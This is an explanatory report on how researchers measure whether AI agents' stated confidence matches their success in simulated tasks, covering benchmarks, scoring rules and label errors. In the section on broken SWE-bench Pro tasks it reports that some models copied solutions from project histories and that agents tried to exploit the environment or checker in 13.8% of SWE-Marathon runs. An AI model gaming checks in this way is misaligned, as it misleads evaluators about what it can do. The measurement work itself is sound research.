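# Measuring whether AI agents' confidence matches their success in simulated tasks

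## What it means for an agent's confidence to be calibrated

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools or acting in an environment. Users can ask an agent how likely it is to succeed at a task, and it will usually give a number. Calibration is how closely such numbers match what happens. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Meteorologists worked out the main ideas decades ago for rain forecasts. Researchers now apply them to agents, mostly in simulated tasks, where they can check the outcome.

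*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a software engineer who wants a coding agent to fix an error in an authentication service. Before any code exists, she asks for the chance of success and gets an estimate of 72%. A second agent watches the work and estimates 78%. Once the patch is complete, a reviewing agent puts the chance that it is correct at 92%, and even a reviewer told to look for bugs puts it at 85%. The engineer now has to decide whether to accept the patch, which in fact does not work, or have a person read it first.

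One failed patch does not discredit an agent's 92% confidence that it would work, since about eight in every hundred such patches are expected to fail. The agent's confidence would be poorly calibrated if, over many patches, those marked 92% worked only half the time. Judging the figure therefore requires many attempts with known results.

### The basic terms

A *run* is one attempt at a task from start to end, which papers also call a trajectory, rollout or episode. A coding agent's run includes everything it does between reading the bug report and submitting the patch. A *simulated scenario* is a task in a controlled environment where researchers can check the outcome, such as a copy of a code repository with a set of tests, or a mock web shop with an instruction to buy a red kettle for under $30.

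The *ground truth* is the checked outcome of a run, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a patch that passes the tests gets a 1. Evaluators must decide what counts as success. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), a study of confidence in agents' runs, instructs its judging model to count partial completion, wrong arguments, skipped confirmations and unrequested actions as failures. An agent that cancels the right booking but skips a required confirmation therefore scores 0.

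*Stated confidence* is the probability of success that the agent itself reports, like the 92%. One prompt in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* asks for a yes-or-no guess and the probability that the guess is right, so "No, 0.8" becomes a stated confidence of 20%. Another prompt uses the probability that the model places on the word TRUE as its next output, which is a different quantity because the model never writes the number down. The definition fits Kaddour and colleagues' estimates only loosely, because they come from separate agents that run on the same underlying model as the agent doing the work, but with different instructions and sometimes less information.

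The *base rate* is the share of runs in a test that succeed. The coding model GPT-5.2-Codex had a base rate of 35% on the 100 programming tasks that Kaddour and colleagues gave it. Its base rate would be higher on easier tasks.

An agent is *calibrated* if Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every confidence value p that it uses, where c is its confidence and Y is the outcome (1 for success). For example, an agent that gives 50 runs a confidence of 70% and completes 35 of them is calibrated at that value. *Overconfidence* is the mean confidence minus the actual success rate, when the difference is positive. Reviewing agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex gave its patches an average confidence of 73%, almost 40 points above the actual success rate. This average can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose an agent gives 20% to half of its runs and 50% to the other half, and 35% of the runs in each half succeed.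 Its overconfidence is zero, even though each confidence value is off by 15 points.

*Discrimination* is how well an agent's confidence separates runs that succeed from runs that fail, regardless of how high or low its confidence is overall. An agent that reports 12% confidence on every patch that works and 11% on every patch that fails has perfect discrimination.

### Why calibration and discrimination come apart

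If an agent succeeds on 35 of 100 runs and reports 35% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but an engineer can't use its confidence to tell good patches from bad ones. Suppose it instead reports 95% on each of the 35 successful runs and 85% on each of the 65 failed ones. It now ranks every success above every failure, but its mean confidence is 88.5%, more than 50 points above its success rate. An engineer who takes 85% at face value will accept a patch that is certain to fail.

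What she would like is something closer to this: the agent marks 40 runs at 80%, and 32 of them succeed; it marks the other 60 at 5%, and 3 succeed. These figures are calibrated and they also sort. They are still far from perfect, since eight bad patches sit among the forty that look good, but she can see where a human reader's time would be best spent. (How to turn such figures into a rule for calling in a person is a matter for a later section.)

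Someone with a record of past runs can correct the agent that says 95% and 85% by reading 95% as "works" and 85% as "fails". Relabelling doesn't help with the agent that always says 35%, because every task would still get the same label. In that sense, discrimination is harder to obtain than calibration. Calibration matters when someone uses the stated confidence as a probability, for instance to weigh the effort of a review against the expected damage from a bad patch.

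Weather forecasters faced both parts of this problem early. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a way to score forecasts that would not tempt U.S. Weather Bureau forecasters to report probabilities they didn't believe. The Brier score, as it is now known, is based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Brier scored ten real forecasts, for occasions on which it rained three times, and they received 0.19 on his scale of 0 to 2. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another would have done best to say 30% every time, for a score of 0.42. The constant agent described above uses this strategy, which earns some credit but not much.

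Brier also warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. Their usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1. A second table in his paper, drawn from 85 forecasts, shows forecasts that were in the right order but poorly calibrated. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 20%, and the share rose steadily as the forecasts increased, but it reached only half for forecasts of 80% or more.

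Sanders (1963), studying forecasts by instructors and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided forecasting into sorting and labeling. The forecaster sorts occasions into groups from less to more likely and labels each group with a probability. Sanders showed that the Brier score is the sum of a measure of sorting and a measure of labeling. Sorting is close to what the literature on agents calls discrimination, and labeling is calibration.

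In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large language models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions when the questions were in a suitable format. They then studied two other probabilities that a model can estimate. P(True) is the probability that a proposed answer is correct, which the model estimates after seeing both the question and the answer. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, which it estimates before any answer is proposed. To get a ground truth for P(IK), they sampled 30 answers to each question and used the fraction that were correct, so a question with 20 correct answers had a true value of two thirds.

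The researchers trained a 52-billion-parameter model on trivia questions to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, and then tested it on arithmetic. In about 93% of comparisons, it gave a higher probability to a problem it could usually solve than to one it usually could not. Yet its Brier score was 0.194 on today's scale from 0 to 1, not much better than the 0.25 that results from always answering 50%. After training on arithmetic and other tasks as well, the score fell to 0.042, while the ranking, which had little room to improve, rose to about 99%. Much of the gain must have come from more accurate probabilities rather than better ranking. On tasks outside their training, the models were mostly underconfident, whereas agents are usually overconfident.

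*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports the same separation for agents. Every model tested was overconfident, but most still did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could do from tasks they could not.

### From one answer to a whole run

An agent's success depends on a chain of outputs, whereas a model that answers a question produces a single output that can be checked once. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a simple calculation of how this affects success. If each step has a 99% chance of succeeding, the steps are independent and one failed step makes the whole run fail, then 90% of runs succeed at 10 steps, 61% at 50 and 37% at 100. High confidence in each step can therefore be justified even when the run as a whole will probably fail.

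Real steps are not independent, though, and that makes the sum harder than multiplication. Let two steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and let ρ be the correlation between their outcomes. The chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and their outcomes are uncorrelated, both succeed 81% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, both succeed 85.5% of the time. Lin and colleagues give an extreme example in which a coin toss determines both outcomes. Suppose both steps succeed on heads and both fail on tails. An agent that reports 50% confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated step by step, and multiplying its reports gives 25%, but the run succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the agent's reports are still perfectly calibrated at each step and their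 product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds.

Calibration at each step does not guarantee calibration for the whole run, and the estimate for the run can be too high or too low. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, Lin and colleagues found that success at one step was correlated with success at earlier steps, and that multiplying the steps' success rates gave too low an estimate beyond the first few steps. Their argument assumes that no later step can repair a failed one. Many agents retry a failed call or change their plan, which further weakens the link between success at each step and success in the run.

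The environment adds its own uncertainty. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) point to interfaces that fail, tools that return noisy data and agents that misuse a tool's functions. The model can detect little of this by examining itself. For example, self-examination won't show that a search tool has returned an outdated page. A call with a plausible but wrong argument is worse, because it often produces a result that looks valid, and the agent builds on it. Zhang and colleagues describe how one bad early choice, such as the wrong tool, can "poison" everything after it, so that the agent ends with high confidence in a wrong result. Each of its last steps may be sensible given what came before, so checking only the final step may not reveal the error.

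"Is this step right?" and "will this run succeed?" need separate answers. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) argues that in long tasks the first question often has no definite answer. An agent that has to find a mug may reasonably look first in the cupboard or on the table. Because many paths lead to success, Hathidara treats the run's eventual outcome as the only label that matters. At every step, the agent's confidence should match the probability that the run will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. Each step gets the label of its run, so a trip to the wrong cupboard is labeled 1, for success, if the agent eventually gets the mug.

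Lin and colleagues consider defining a step as correct if success is still possible after it. Under this definition, a run succeeds exactly when every step is correct. But nobody can observe during a run whether success is still possible, and estimating that is the same problem as estimating whether the run will succeed.

Kaddour and colleagues explicitly move from answers to runs by extending P(IK) to P(IS), "probability that I succeed". P(IS) is the chance that an agent built on a given model completes a given task, conditional on the information available at the time of asking. Before the run starts, that information is the task description and perhaps the code. Later it includes part of the run, and at the end it includes the finished patch. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), a study of coding agents, defines its target as the probability of success given the complete run.

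A single run can therefore have several correct confidence figures. An agent with a base rate of 35% and no other information should report 35% at the start. If it then deletes a file that it needs and cannot restore, it should report a figure close to zero, though the earlier 35% was still a sound forecast. For the same reason, Lin and colleagues require calibration at each checkpoint separately. If the checkpoints were pooled, underconfidence early in a run could cancel overconfidence near the end.

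## How simulated scenarios supply the ground truth

To find out whether an agent succeeds about 35% of the time when it reports 35% confidence, an evaluator needs many runs and a reliable verdict on each. In ordinary use, verdicts come slowly or not at all. A faulty patch, for example, may sit in a product for months before anyone notices the bug. In a simulated scenario, a program can usually check the outcome as soon as the run ends.

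### The test procedure

The evaluator first chooses the tasks. Kaddour and colleagues drew theirs at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming problems from real software projects. Calibration depends on the mix of tasks. For example, an agent that always estimates a 50% chance of success looks perfectly calibrated on a set where it solves half the tasks, but overconfident on a harder set.

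Next, the evaluator fixes the limits on each run and the agent itself, which consists of the model, its instructions, its tools and the program that connects them. Deng, Da and colleagues, who introduced the collection in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), allowed every model at most 50 turns. A limit like this changes the question that the agent is answering, because an agent that usually needs 60 turns to finish a task will usually fail it with only 50. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety describes the hardware in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* because infrastructure can also affect coding results.

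The agent then attempts the tasks, and the evaluator records its confidence at set moments. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates before the run, at 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps, and after it. They gave the assessing agents read-only access to the code so they couldn't see test results. Hathidara had the agent write a number from 0 to 100 beside every action and counted a missing or garbled number as 50%. In one of his tests on a mock web shop, the untrained model wrote a usable number only 8% of the time, so most of its recorded confidence scores were presumably the 50% default.

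Last comes the check, and some runs never get that far. For *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), Raghu, Pandey and Pandey ran an agent 500 times in the same mock shop. In 192 runs the agent produced output that the software could not parse, and another 145 hit the step limit. That left 163 runs with a known outcome, just under a third. The runs that hit the limit were about three times as long as the finished ones, which suggests that they involved harder tasks. An evaluator who simply drops them ends up testing the agent on the easier part of the set. (How to score cut-off runs is a matter for a later section.)

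### How each environment decides success

Text games provide the cleanest checks of whether an agent succeeded. TextWorld, a program that generates such games, stores the game world as a list of facts, such as "the apple is in the fridge." According to *TextWorld* (2018), each game has a set of winning conditions, such as the player carrying the apple, and the player wins on reaching any state that meets them all, regardless of the route taken. The generator also guarantees that the game can be won from the starting position, so no failure is due to an impossible task.

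Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues built *ALFWorld* (2020) on TextWorld, with six kinds of household chore. *NeSyPr* (2025), a study of agents that plan in such environments, gives some of the goals in logical form. One goal is met if any hot egg is in any garbage can. Shridhar and colleagues also report partial credit. If the task is to put a hot potato on the countertop, an agent that puts an unheated one there has met one of three conditions. A calibration test that treats success as all or nothing still records the outcome as 0. The program checks the result against its own list of facts, so an agent's claim that the potato is hot does not affect the score.

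The mock shop is harder to judge, because a purchase can be nearly right. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, filled a simulated store with 1.18 million real products from Amazon. They showed crowd workers a target product and had them write an instruction for buying it. The run ends when the agent clicks "Buy", and the program then computes a score:

score = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + price met) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1).

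"Price met" is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. Suppose the instruction asks for a fast-boiling kettle, in red, for under $30. An agent that buys the right kettle in blue for $25 meets the attribute and price requirements but not the color option, so it scores two thirds. The type match lowers the score for a different kind of product with the same attributes, such as plant-based meat instead of butter when both are "cruelty-free". Only a score of 1 counts as success, but products other than the original target can earn it.

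This check depends on how the program tags each product. One instruction in the paper is to find sneakers that are "good in rain weather" with "puffy soles", and the hidden attributes behind it are "waterproof" and "soft sole". A suitable shoe without those tags would lose points. The best human shoppers in the study succeeded only 59.6% of the time, and Yao and colleagues suspect that impatience was part of the reason.

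In τ²-bench, the agent works in customer service, and a second language model plays the customer from a written scenario. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes several possible checks. One compares the database after the conversation with the one a correct agent would have left. The match must be strict, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), so an order that should read "refunded" has to read exactly that. Another check is whether the agent told the customer what they needed to know.

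The phone-support tasks in τ²-bench work differently because the customer also has a simulated phone and can, for example, switch off airplane mode when the agent suggests it. The program tests statements about the final state, such as "the service is connected". Barres and colleagues built these tasks from small faults, each with one function to cause it, one to repair it and one to check the repair. Before using a task, they used a program to confirm that the checks pass after all the repairs and not before.

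A database check can miss failures such as a skipped confirmation. An agent that cancels the right booking without asking leaves the same database as one that asked first, but the judging model in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* counts the skipped confirmation as a failure. The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues found that its error rate was 16% in phone support (6% critical) and 40% in the retail tasks (12% critical), so an agent may fail because the customer gave it the wrong details. These outcomes can still be used if the question is whether the run will succeed, because an agent that deals with unreliable customers should lower its confidence accordingly.

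SWE-bench Pro uses the tests that programmers write for their own code. Deng and colleagues searched the histories of software projects for pairs of consecutive versions where the later version resolved an issue. The agent gets the earlier version in a container, an isolated copy of the computing environment, along with a description of the problem. After the agent submits its patch, the evaluator runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. Others already pass on the old code and must still pass, which catches patches that break something else. The patch succeeds if it passes both groups.

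The developers' change, without its tests, serves as a reference solution. Deng and colleagues ran the tests on this solution several times and dropped any task where it did not pass consistently. The tests still only approximate what the developers wanted, whereas in ALFWorld a hot egg in the garbage can is the entire goal. A patch can pass every test without fixing the bug, or fix the bug in a way the tests do not allow for.

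### Replaying a run to estimate its true chance

When an agent gives itself a 70% chance of completing a simulated task, the evaluator can check that estimate by restoring the starting point and letting the same agent try again many times, since a single outcome isn't enough to judge it. If 62 of 100 attempts succeed, the agent's chance on that task was about 62%, and 70% was a little high.

The evaluator can also restore a run from the middle, by saving the files, the database and the conversation at step 20, for example, and having the agent finish from there many times. Raghu and colleagues define the true probability at a step as the success rate over many such completions, with the agent and the environment unchanged. Comparing the success rates from just before and just after an action can then measure the action's effect. If 60 of 100 completions succeed from the moment before an agent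 deletes a file, and 5 of 100 from the moment after, the agent's confidence should drop by about 55 percentage points. This kind of measurement is hard to get outside a simulation, because real customers won't repeat part of a conversation a hundred times.

Replays also reveal errors that cancel out when an evaluator pools tasks. The agent that says 35% every time may be perfectly calibrated overall. But replays might show that it always solves some tasks, where its confidence is 65 points too low, and never solves the others, where its confidence is 35 points too high.

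The estimate has a sampling error, which depends on the true success rate p and the number of replays n:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

With a true success rate of 0.5 and 100 replays, the standard error is 0.05, so the estimate will fall between about 0.40 and 0.60 in 95% of experiments. Halving the error takes 400 replays. At a true rate of 0.9, 100 replays give a standard error of 0.03. With six attempts per task, the number Hathidara used in live training, the standard error at a true rate of 0.5 is about 0.20, so six attempts give only a very rough estimate of the success rate on any single task.

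Replays take much more time and computing as tasks get longer. Kaddour and colleagues' runs lasted up to roughly 15 minutes, so 100 replays of one task could take 25 hours if they ran one after another. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, the average attempt uses 27.2 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so 100 replays of one such task would use about 2.7 billion. Running many tasks once each and pooling the results takes much less time and computing, but has the blind spot just described.

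Replays also require the same starting point. TextWorld moves from one state to the next by fixed rules, and WebShop's search engine always returns the same results for the same query. Most of the variation comes from the model, which typically picks its words partly at random. But the original WebShop also drew prices and price limits at random, so the same instruction could set a slightly different task on a second attempt. *ExpeL* (2023), a study of agents that learn from past attempts, used average values to remove this variation. In τ²-bench, a language model plays the customer and may answer differently each time. Replays there estimate the agent's chance of success across the customer's possible responses, which is usually what an evaluator wants to know.

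### When the label is wrong

Extra replays reduce sampling error but don't correct a wrong label. If a faulty test rejects every correct patch, 100 replays will give a precise but wrong estimate of zero for the agent's chance of success.

Where no program can check the outcome, researchers often have another language model judge it. Suppose the judge errs at rate e in both directions: it rejects a fraction e of the successful runs and accepts the same fraction of the failed ones. If the true success rate is p, the apparent rate is

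p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

Suppose an agent is 95% confident and does succeed in 95% of its runs, but the judge mislabels 7% of successes and 7% of failures. The judge accepts 93% of the successes, which are 88.35% of all runs, and 7% of the failures, which are another 0.35%. The agent therefore appears to succeed 88.7% of the time, and an evaluator will wrongly conclude that it is about 6 percentage points overconfident.

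Zhang and colleagues used a judge of this kind in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, mostly for question-answering tasks. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the question, a reference answer and the agent's final answer, and asked whether the agent's answer was correct or incorrect. On a subset they checked, the judge agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time. If the experts were always right and the judge was equally likely to misjudge correct and incorrect answers, it would distort the success rate as follows.

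| True success rate | Apparent rate, 5% error | Apparent rate, 7% error | Apparent rate, 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 88.7% | 86.0% |
| 70% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 11.3% | 14.0% |

The distortion pulls measured success rates toward 50%, so a calibrated agent looks overconfident when it is sure of success and underconfident when it is sure of failure. With a 10% error rate, no group of runs can be expected to show a success rate above 90%, however good the agent. This does the most harm at high confidence, when people are most likely to let the agent act alone. Measured discrimination also falls, because some runs that the agent rightly expected to fail are counted as successes.

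An evaluator who knows the judge's error rate can reverse the formula to recover the average success rate, but not to identify which runs were mislabeled. Overall agreement isn't enough for this, because it doesn't separate failed runs the judge accepted from successful runs it rejected. If an agent truly succeeds 35% of the time, a judge that accepts 7% of failed runs and makes no other errors will give a success rate of about 39.6%, while one that only errs by rejecting 7% of successful runs will give about 32.6%. The formula also assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the agent's confidence, which is doubtful. The agent may be confident in a plausible wrong answer that the judge also accepts, and the label then hides the overconfidence the test was meant to find.

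### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

Sandbox tests can also be wrong, even though they seem more reliable than a judge's opinion. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of them are broken. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, in which it had also found faults.

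An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their descriptions, their tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. AI agents with access to the code investigated each one several times before a researcher decided which were broken, identifying 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

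Three of the four kinds of fault cause correct work to be rejected. Overly strict tests require details that the task description never mentions. Underspecified descriptions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer. Misleading descriptions point the agent toward the wrong behavior or contradict the tests. The fourth fault, low coverage, lets incomplete patches pass because the tests check too little of the requested feature. The engineers picked low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review. In both reviews, the main problem with most of the broken tasks was a fault that causes correct patches to fail.

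An independent audit on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, gives more weight to lenient tests. The auditor examined 100 random tasks, with analyses by the model Claude, and found many in which the tests barely checked the requested behavior. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied an address. In another, an agent that did what the description asked would fail, because a developer had written an "is not one of" operator that behaved like "is one of" and the tests treated the mistake as correct. An audit by one person with a model's help is weaker evidence than a review by five engineers per task. Still, OpenAI's engineers saw only the tasks that the filter had flagged, and the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. Lenient tests produce few failures, so OpenAI may have undercounted such tests.

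Deng and colleagues anticipated some of these problems. They had people review the tests, and added lists of requirements and the names of expected functions so the tests would not reject valid alternatives. But checking the tests against the reference solution cannot detect an overly strict test, because the developers wrote the test and the solution together. It also cannot detect the inverted operator, because the original code had the same mistake.

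Agents can also pass broken tasks. OpenAI notes that the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests may explain part of that. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' histories, which is why the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In SWE-Marathon, agents tried to exploit the environment or the checker in 13.8% of runs.

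These faults are relevant to the gap that Kaddour and colleagues found between GPT-5.2-Codex's 35% success rate and its reviewers' average confidence of 73%. If 34 of the 100 tasks were broken, in line with the engineers' count, and all 34 had rejected a working patch, the true success rate would be 69% and most of the gap would disappear. That is an extreme case, since some broken tasks accept bad patches and agents surely write bad patches for others. Correcting for bad patches that passed lenient tests would widen the gap instead.

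## Scoring one confidence figure per task

Each task yields a pair of numbers, the agent's confidence c and the outcome y. The common measures all summarize these pairs, but they can rank the same agents differently.

Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks. It gives 10 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 6 of those succeed. It gives the other 10 a confidence of 0.6, and 3 of those succeed. Its success rate is 45% and its mean confidence is 75%, so it is overconfident by 30 points. Its confidence is still informative, because the tasks it rated higher succeeded twice as often.

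### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram shows confidence on the horizontal axis and the success rate on the vertical axis. The evaluator sorts the runs into bins by confidence and plots one point for each bin. A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The example's two points, (0.9, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.3), are both 0.3 below the diagonal.

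The diagram shows at which confidence levels an agent is miscalibrated, which a single number cannot show. But a point based on ten runs looks the same as one based on a thousand unless the evaluator prints the counts beside the points. A success rate of 6 in 10 has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Even so, bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the results in the example. If the agent's 90% were accurate, it would complete six or fewer of ten tasks only about 1% of the time, and if its 60% were accurate, it would complete three or fewer about 5% of the time. The evaluator can conclude from these twenty tasks that the agent is very likely overconfident, but can't estimate precisely by how much.

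Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − c_b|.

Here N is the number of runs, n_b the number in bin b, s_b their success rate and c_b their mean confidence. Each bin in the example holds half the runs and has a gap of 0.3, so ECE is 0.30. An average gap of 30 points is easy to explain without the formula, which has probably helped make ECE the most widely used measure of calibration.

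The absolute value hides the direction of the error, so an agent that is 30 points underconfident also gets 0.30. A more serious weakness is that ECE doesn't measure discrimination. If the agent reports 0.45 for every task, all 20 runs fall into one bin with a success rate of 0.45, and ECE is 0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can push its ECE toward zero this way, by predicting its overall accuracy. An agent that reports 0.6 for the first ten tasks and 0.3 for the others also gets an ECE of 0, even though it distinguishes between the two groups.

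### The Brier score

The Brier score averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − y)².

At 0.9 confidence, a success has a squared error of 0.01 and a failure has one of 0.81. At 0.6, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36. The example has six successes and four failures at 0.9, and three successes and seven failures at 0.6. Their squared errors total 6.30, an average of 0.315 over the 20 tasks.

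The reason for squaring has to do with honesty. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. Let the true probability of success be p and the reported one r. The expected Brier score is then

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

If an agent reports confidence r and its true chance of success is p, its expected Brier score is (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The last term does not depend on the report, and (r − p)² is zero only when r = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Absolute error is not proper. An agent with a true chance of 70% has an expected absolute error of 0.42 if it reports 0.7, but only 0.30 if it reports 1. Training or selecting agents by absolute error would therefore reward exaggeration.

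Expected calibration error (ECE) isn't a proper score. An agent that knows its chance of success is 0.6 on half its tasks and 0.3 on the other half can report 0.45 on all of them without worsening its ECE, but its expected Brier score worsens from 0.225 to 0.2475.

### Murphy's decomposition

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a split of the Brier score in 1973 that shows where those figures come from. Group the runs by confidence. Within a group that has confidence c and success rate s, the algebra of the proof above gives an average cost of (c − s)² + s(1 − s). In the example, that is 0.09 + 0.24 for the runs at 0.9 and 0.09 + 0.21 for the runs at 0.6. Averaging s(1 − s) over the groups gives the same quantity for the whole test, s̄(1 − s̄), minus the variance of the groups' success rates, where s̄ is the base rate. So

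Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

with

- reliability = Σ (n_b / N)(c_b − s_b)²
- resolution = Σ (n_b / N)(s_b − s̄)²
- uncertainty = s̄(1 − s̄).

The reliability term, despite its name, is higher when calibration is worse. It is zero for a calibrated agent and grows with the gaps in the diagram. In the example it is 0.3² = 0.09. Resolution grows as the groups' success rates move away from the base rate. Both groups here are 15 points from the 45% base rate, so resolution is 0.15² = 0.0225. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.09 − 0.0225 + 0.2475 = 0.315.

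Sanders's split, ten years older, had two parts. His measure of labeling is Murphy's reliability, and his measure of sorting is uncertainty minus resolution, or 0.225 in the example. That is also the score the agent would get if someone replaced its 0.9 with 0.6 and its 0.6 with 0.3, since the correction removes the reliability term and leaves the rest alone. (An evaluator who reads the corrected values off the same 20 outcomes gets a reliability of zero automatically, so a fair test of the correction needs new tasks. How to make such corrections is a matter for a later section.)

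The decomposition is exact when all runs in a group have the same confidence. If an evaluator puts runs with confidences of 0.82 and 0.88 in one bin, the three terms no longer add up to the Brier score, because they leave out the differences inside the bin.

Since uncertainty is part of the score, Brier scores from tests with different base rates are not comparable. On a test where 90% of runs succeed, an agent that always reports 0.9 scores 0.09, far better than the corrected agent's 0.225, even though it can't tell which tasks it is more likely to complete. Forecasters often adjust for this with a skill score, 1 − Brier / uncertainty, which is zero for an agent that always reports the base rate. The original agent's skill is −0.27 and the corrected agent's is 0.09, so as probabilities, the original confidence figures were worse than always reporting the base rate, and the corrected ones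 are only slightly better than that baseline.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score of a run is ln c if it succeeds and ln(1 − c) if it fails. Higher is better, with a maximum of 0. Many papers reverse the sign and call the result log loss. In the example, a success at 0.9 scores −0.11 and a failure scores −2.30, while at 0.6 the scores are −0.51 and −0.92. The mean over the 20 tasks is −0.89. Correcting the confidence figures to 0.6 and 0.3 raises it to −0.64, and an agent that always reports 0.45 gets −0.69.

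This score is also strictly proper. The expected score p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r) has its only maximum where p/r = (1 − p)/(1 − r), which means r = p.

Where it parts from the Brier score is in the cost of being confident and wrong:

| Confidence in a run that fails | Brier cost | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | −4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | −6.91 |
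| 1 | 1 | −∞ |

If the agent had reported 0.999 instead of 0.9 on one of the four failures at 0.9, its Brier score would rise only from 0.315 to 0.324, but its mean log score would fall from −0.89 to −1.12. That drop, from a single run, is almost as large as the gain from the whole correction.

Whether that severity is desirable depends on how people will use the agent's confidence. Suppose an agent claims 99.9% on tasks where its true chance of success is 99%. It fails ten times as often as it claims, which matters a great deal if each failure deletes a customer's records. Its expected Brier score is only 0.00008 worse than that of an agent claiming 99%, a difference no realistic test could detect. Its expected log score is 0.014 worse, which is still small but more than a hundred times larger.

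The log score's severity also means that a few runs can dominate the average, and some of those runs may have the wrong label. If a faulty test rejects a working patch that the agent was rightly 99.9% sure of, the log score gives a very large penalty, whereas the Brier penalty for any one run is at most 1.

Agents sometimes report 100% confidence, and a single failure at that figure makes the mean log score infinitely bad. Evaluators therefore usually cap confidence just below 1, and the cap determines the penalty for such a failure, which is 6.9 with a cap of 0.999 and 9.2 with 0.9999. This probably affects a result from Raghu and colleagues, whose agent's stated confidence on τ²-bench clustered at 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. Over 201 runs, its average log score was 5.66 worse than that of a constant forecast at the base rate. (They averaged over the steps of each run; the next section covers scores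 for a series of forecasts.) A failure at 0.95 adds a penalty of only 3.0, so a gap that large must come mostly from failures at or very near 100%, and its exact size depends as much on the cap as on the agent. The finding that the agent did worse than a constant forecast is therefore more reliable than the figure of 5.66.

### AUROC

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random successful run got higher confidence than a random failed one, with ties counting as half:

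AUROC = Pr(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ Pr(c⁺ = c⁻),

where c⁺ is the confidence in a successful run and c⁻ the confidence in a failed one. The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which the evaluator tries every possible cutoff, plots the share of successes above it against the share of failures above it, and measures the area under the curve.

The example has 9 successes and 11 failures, which make 99 pairs of one success and one failure. The successful run has the higher confidence in 42 pairs, the failed run does in 12, and 45 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (42 + 22.5) / 99, or about 0.65. There are many ties because the agent used only two confidence values. If it had varied its confidence within each group of ten, the same outcomes could have given an AUROC anywhere from 0.42 to 0.88, depending on whether the finer differences were informative.

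*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that any rescaling that keeps confidence figures in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 give the same AUROC of 0.65 as 0.6 and 0.3, or 0.012 and 0.011. In Raghu and colleagues' experiment on τ²-bench, recalibrating the agent's confidence improved the average log score by 5.67 but changed AUROC by only −0.010, well within sampling error. The original figures were badly wrong as probabilities, and even after recalibration they contained almost no information, beating the constant forecast by just 0.008.

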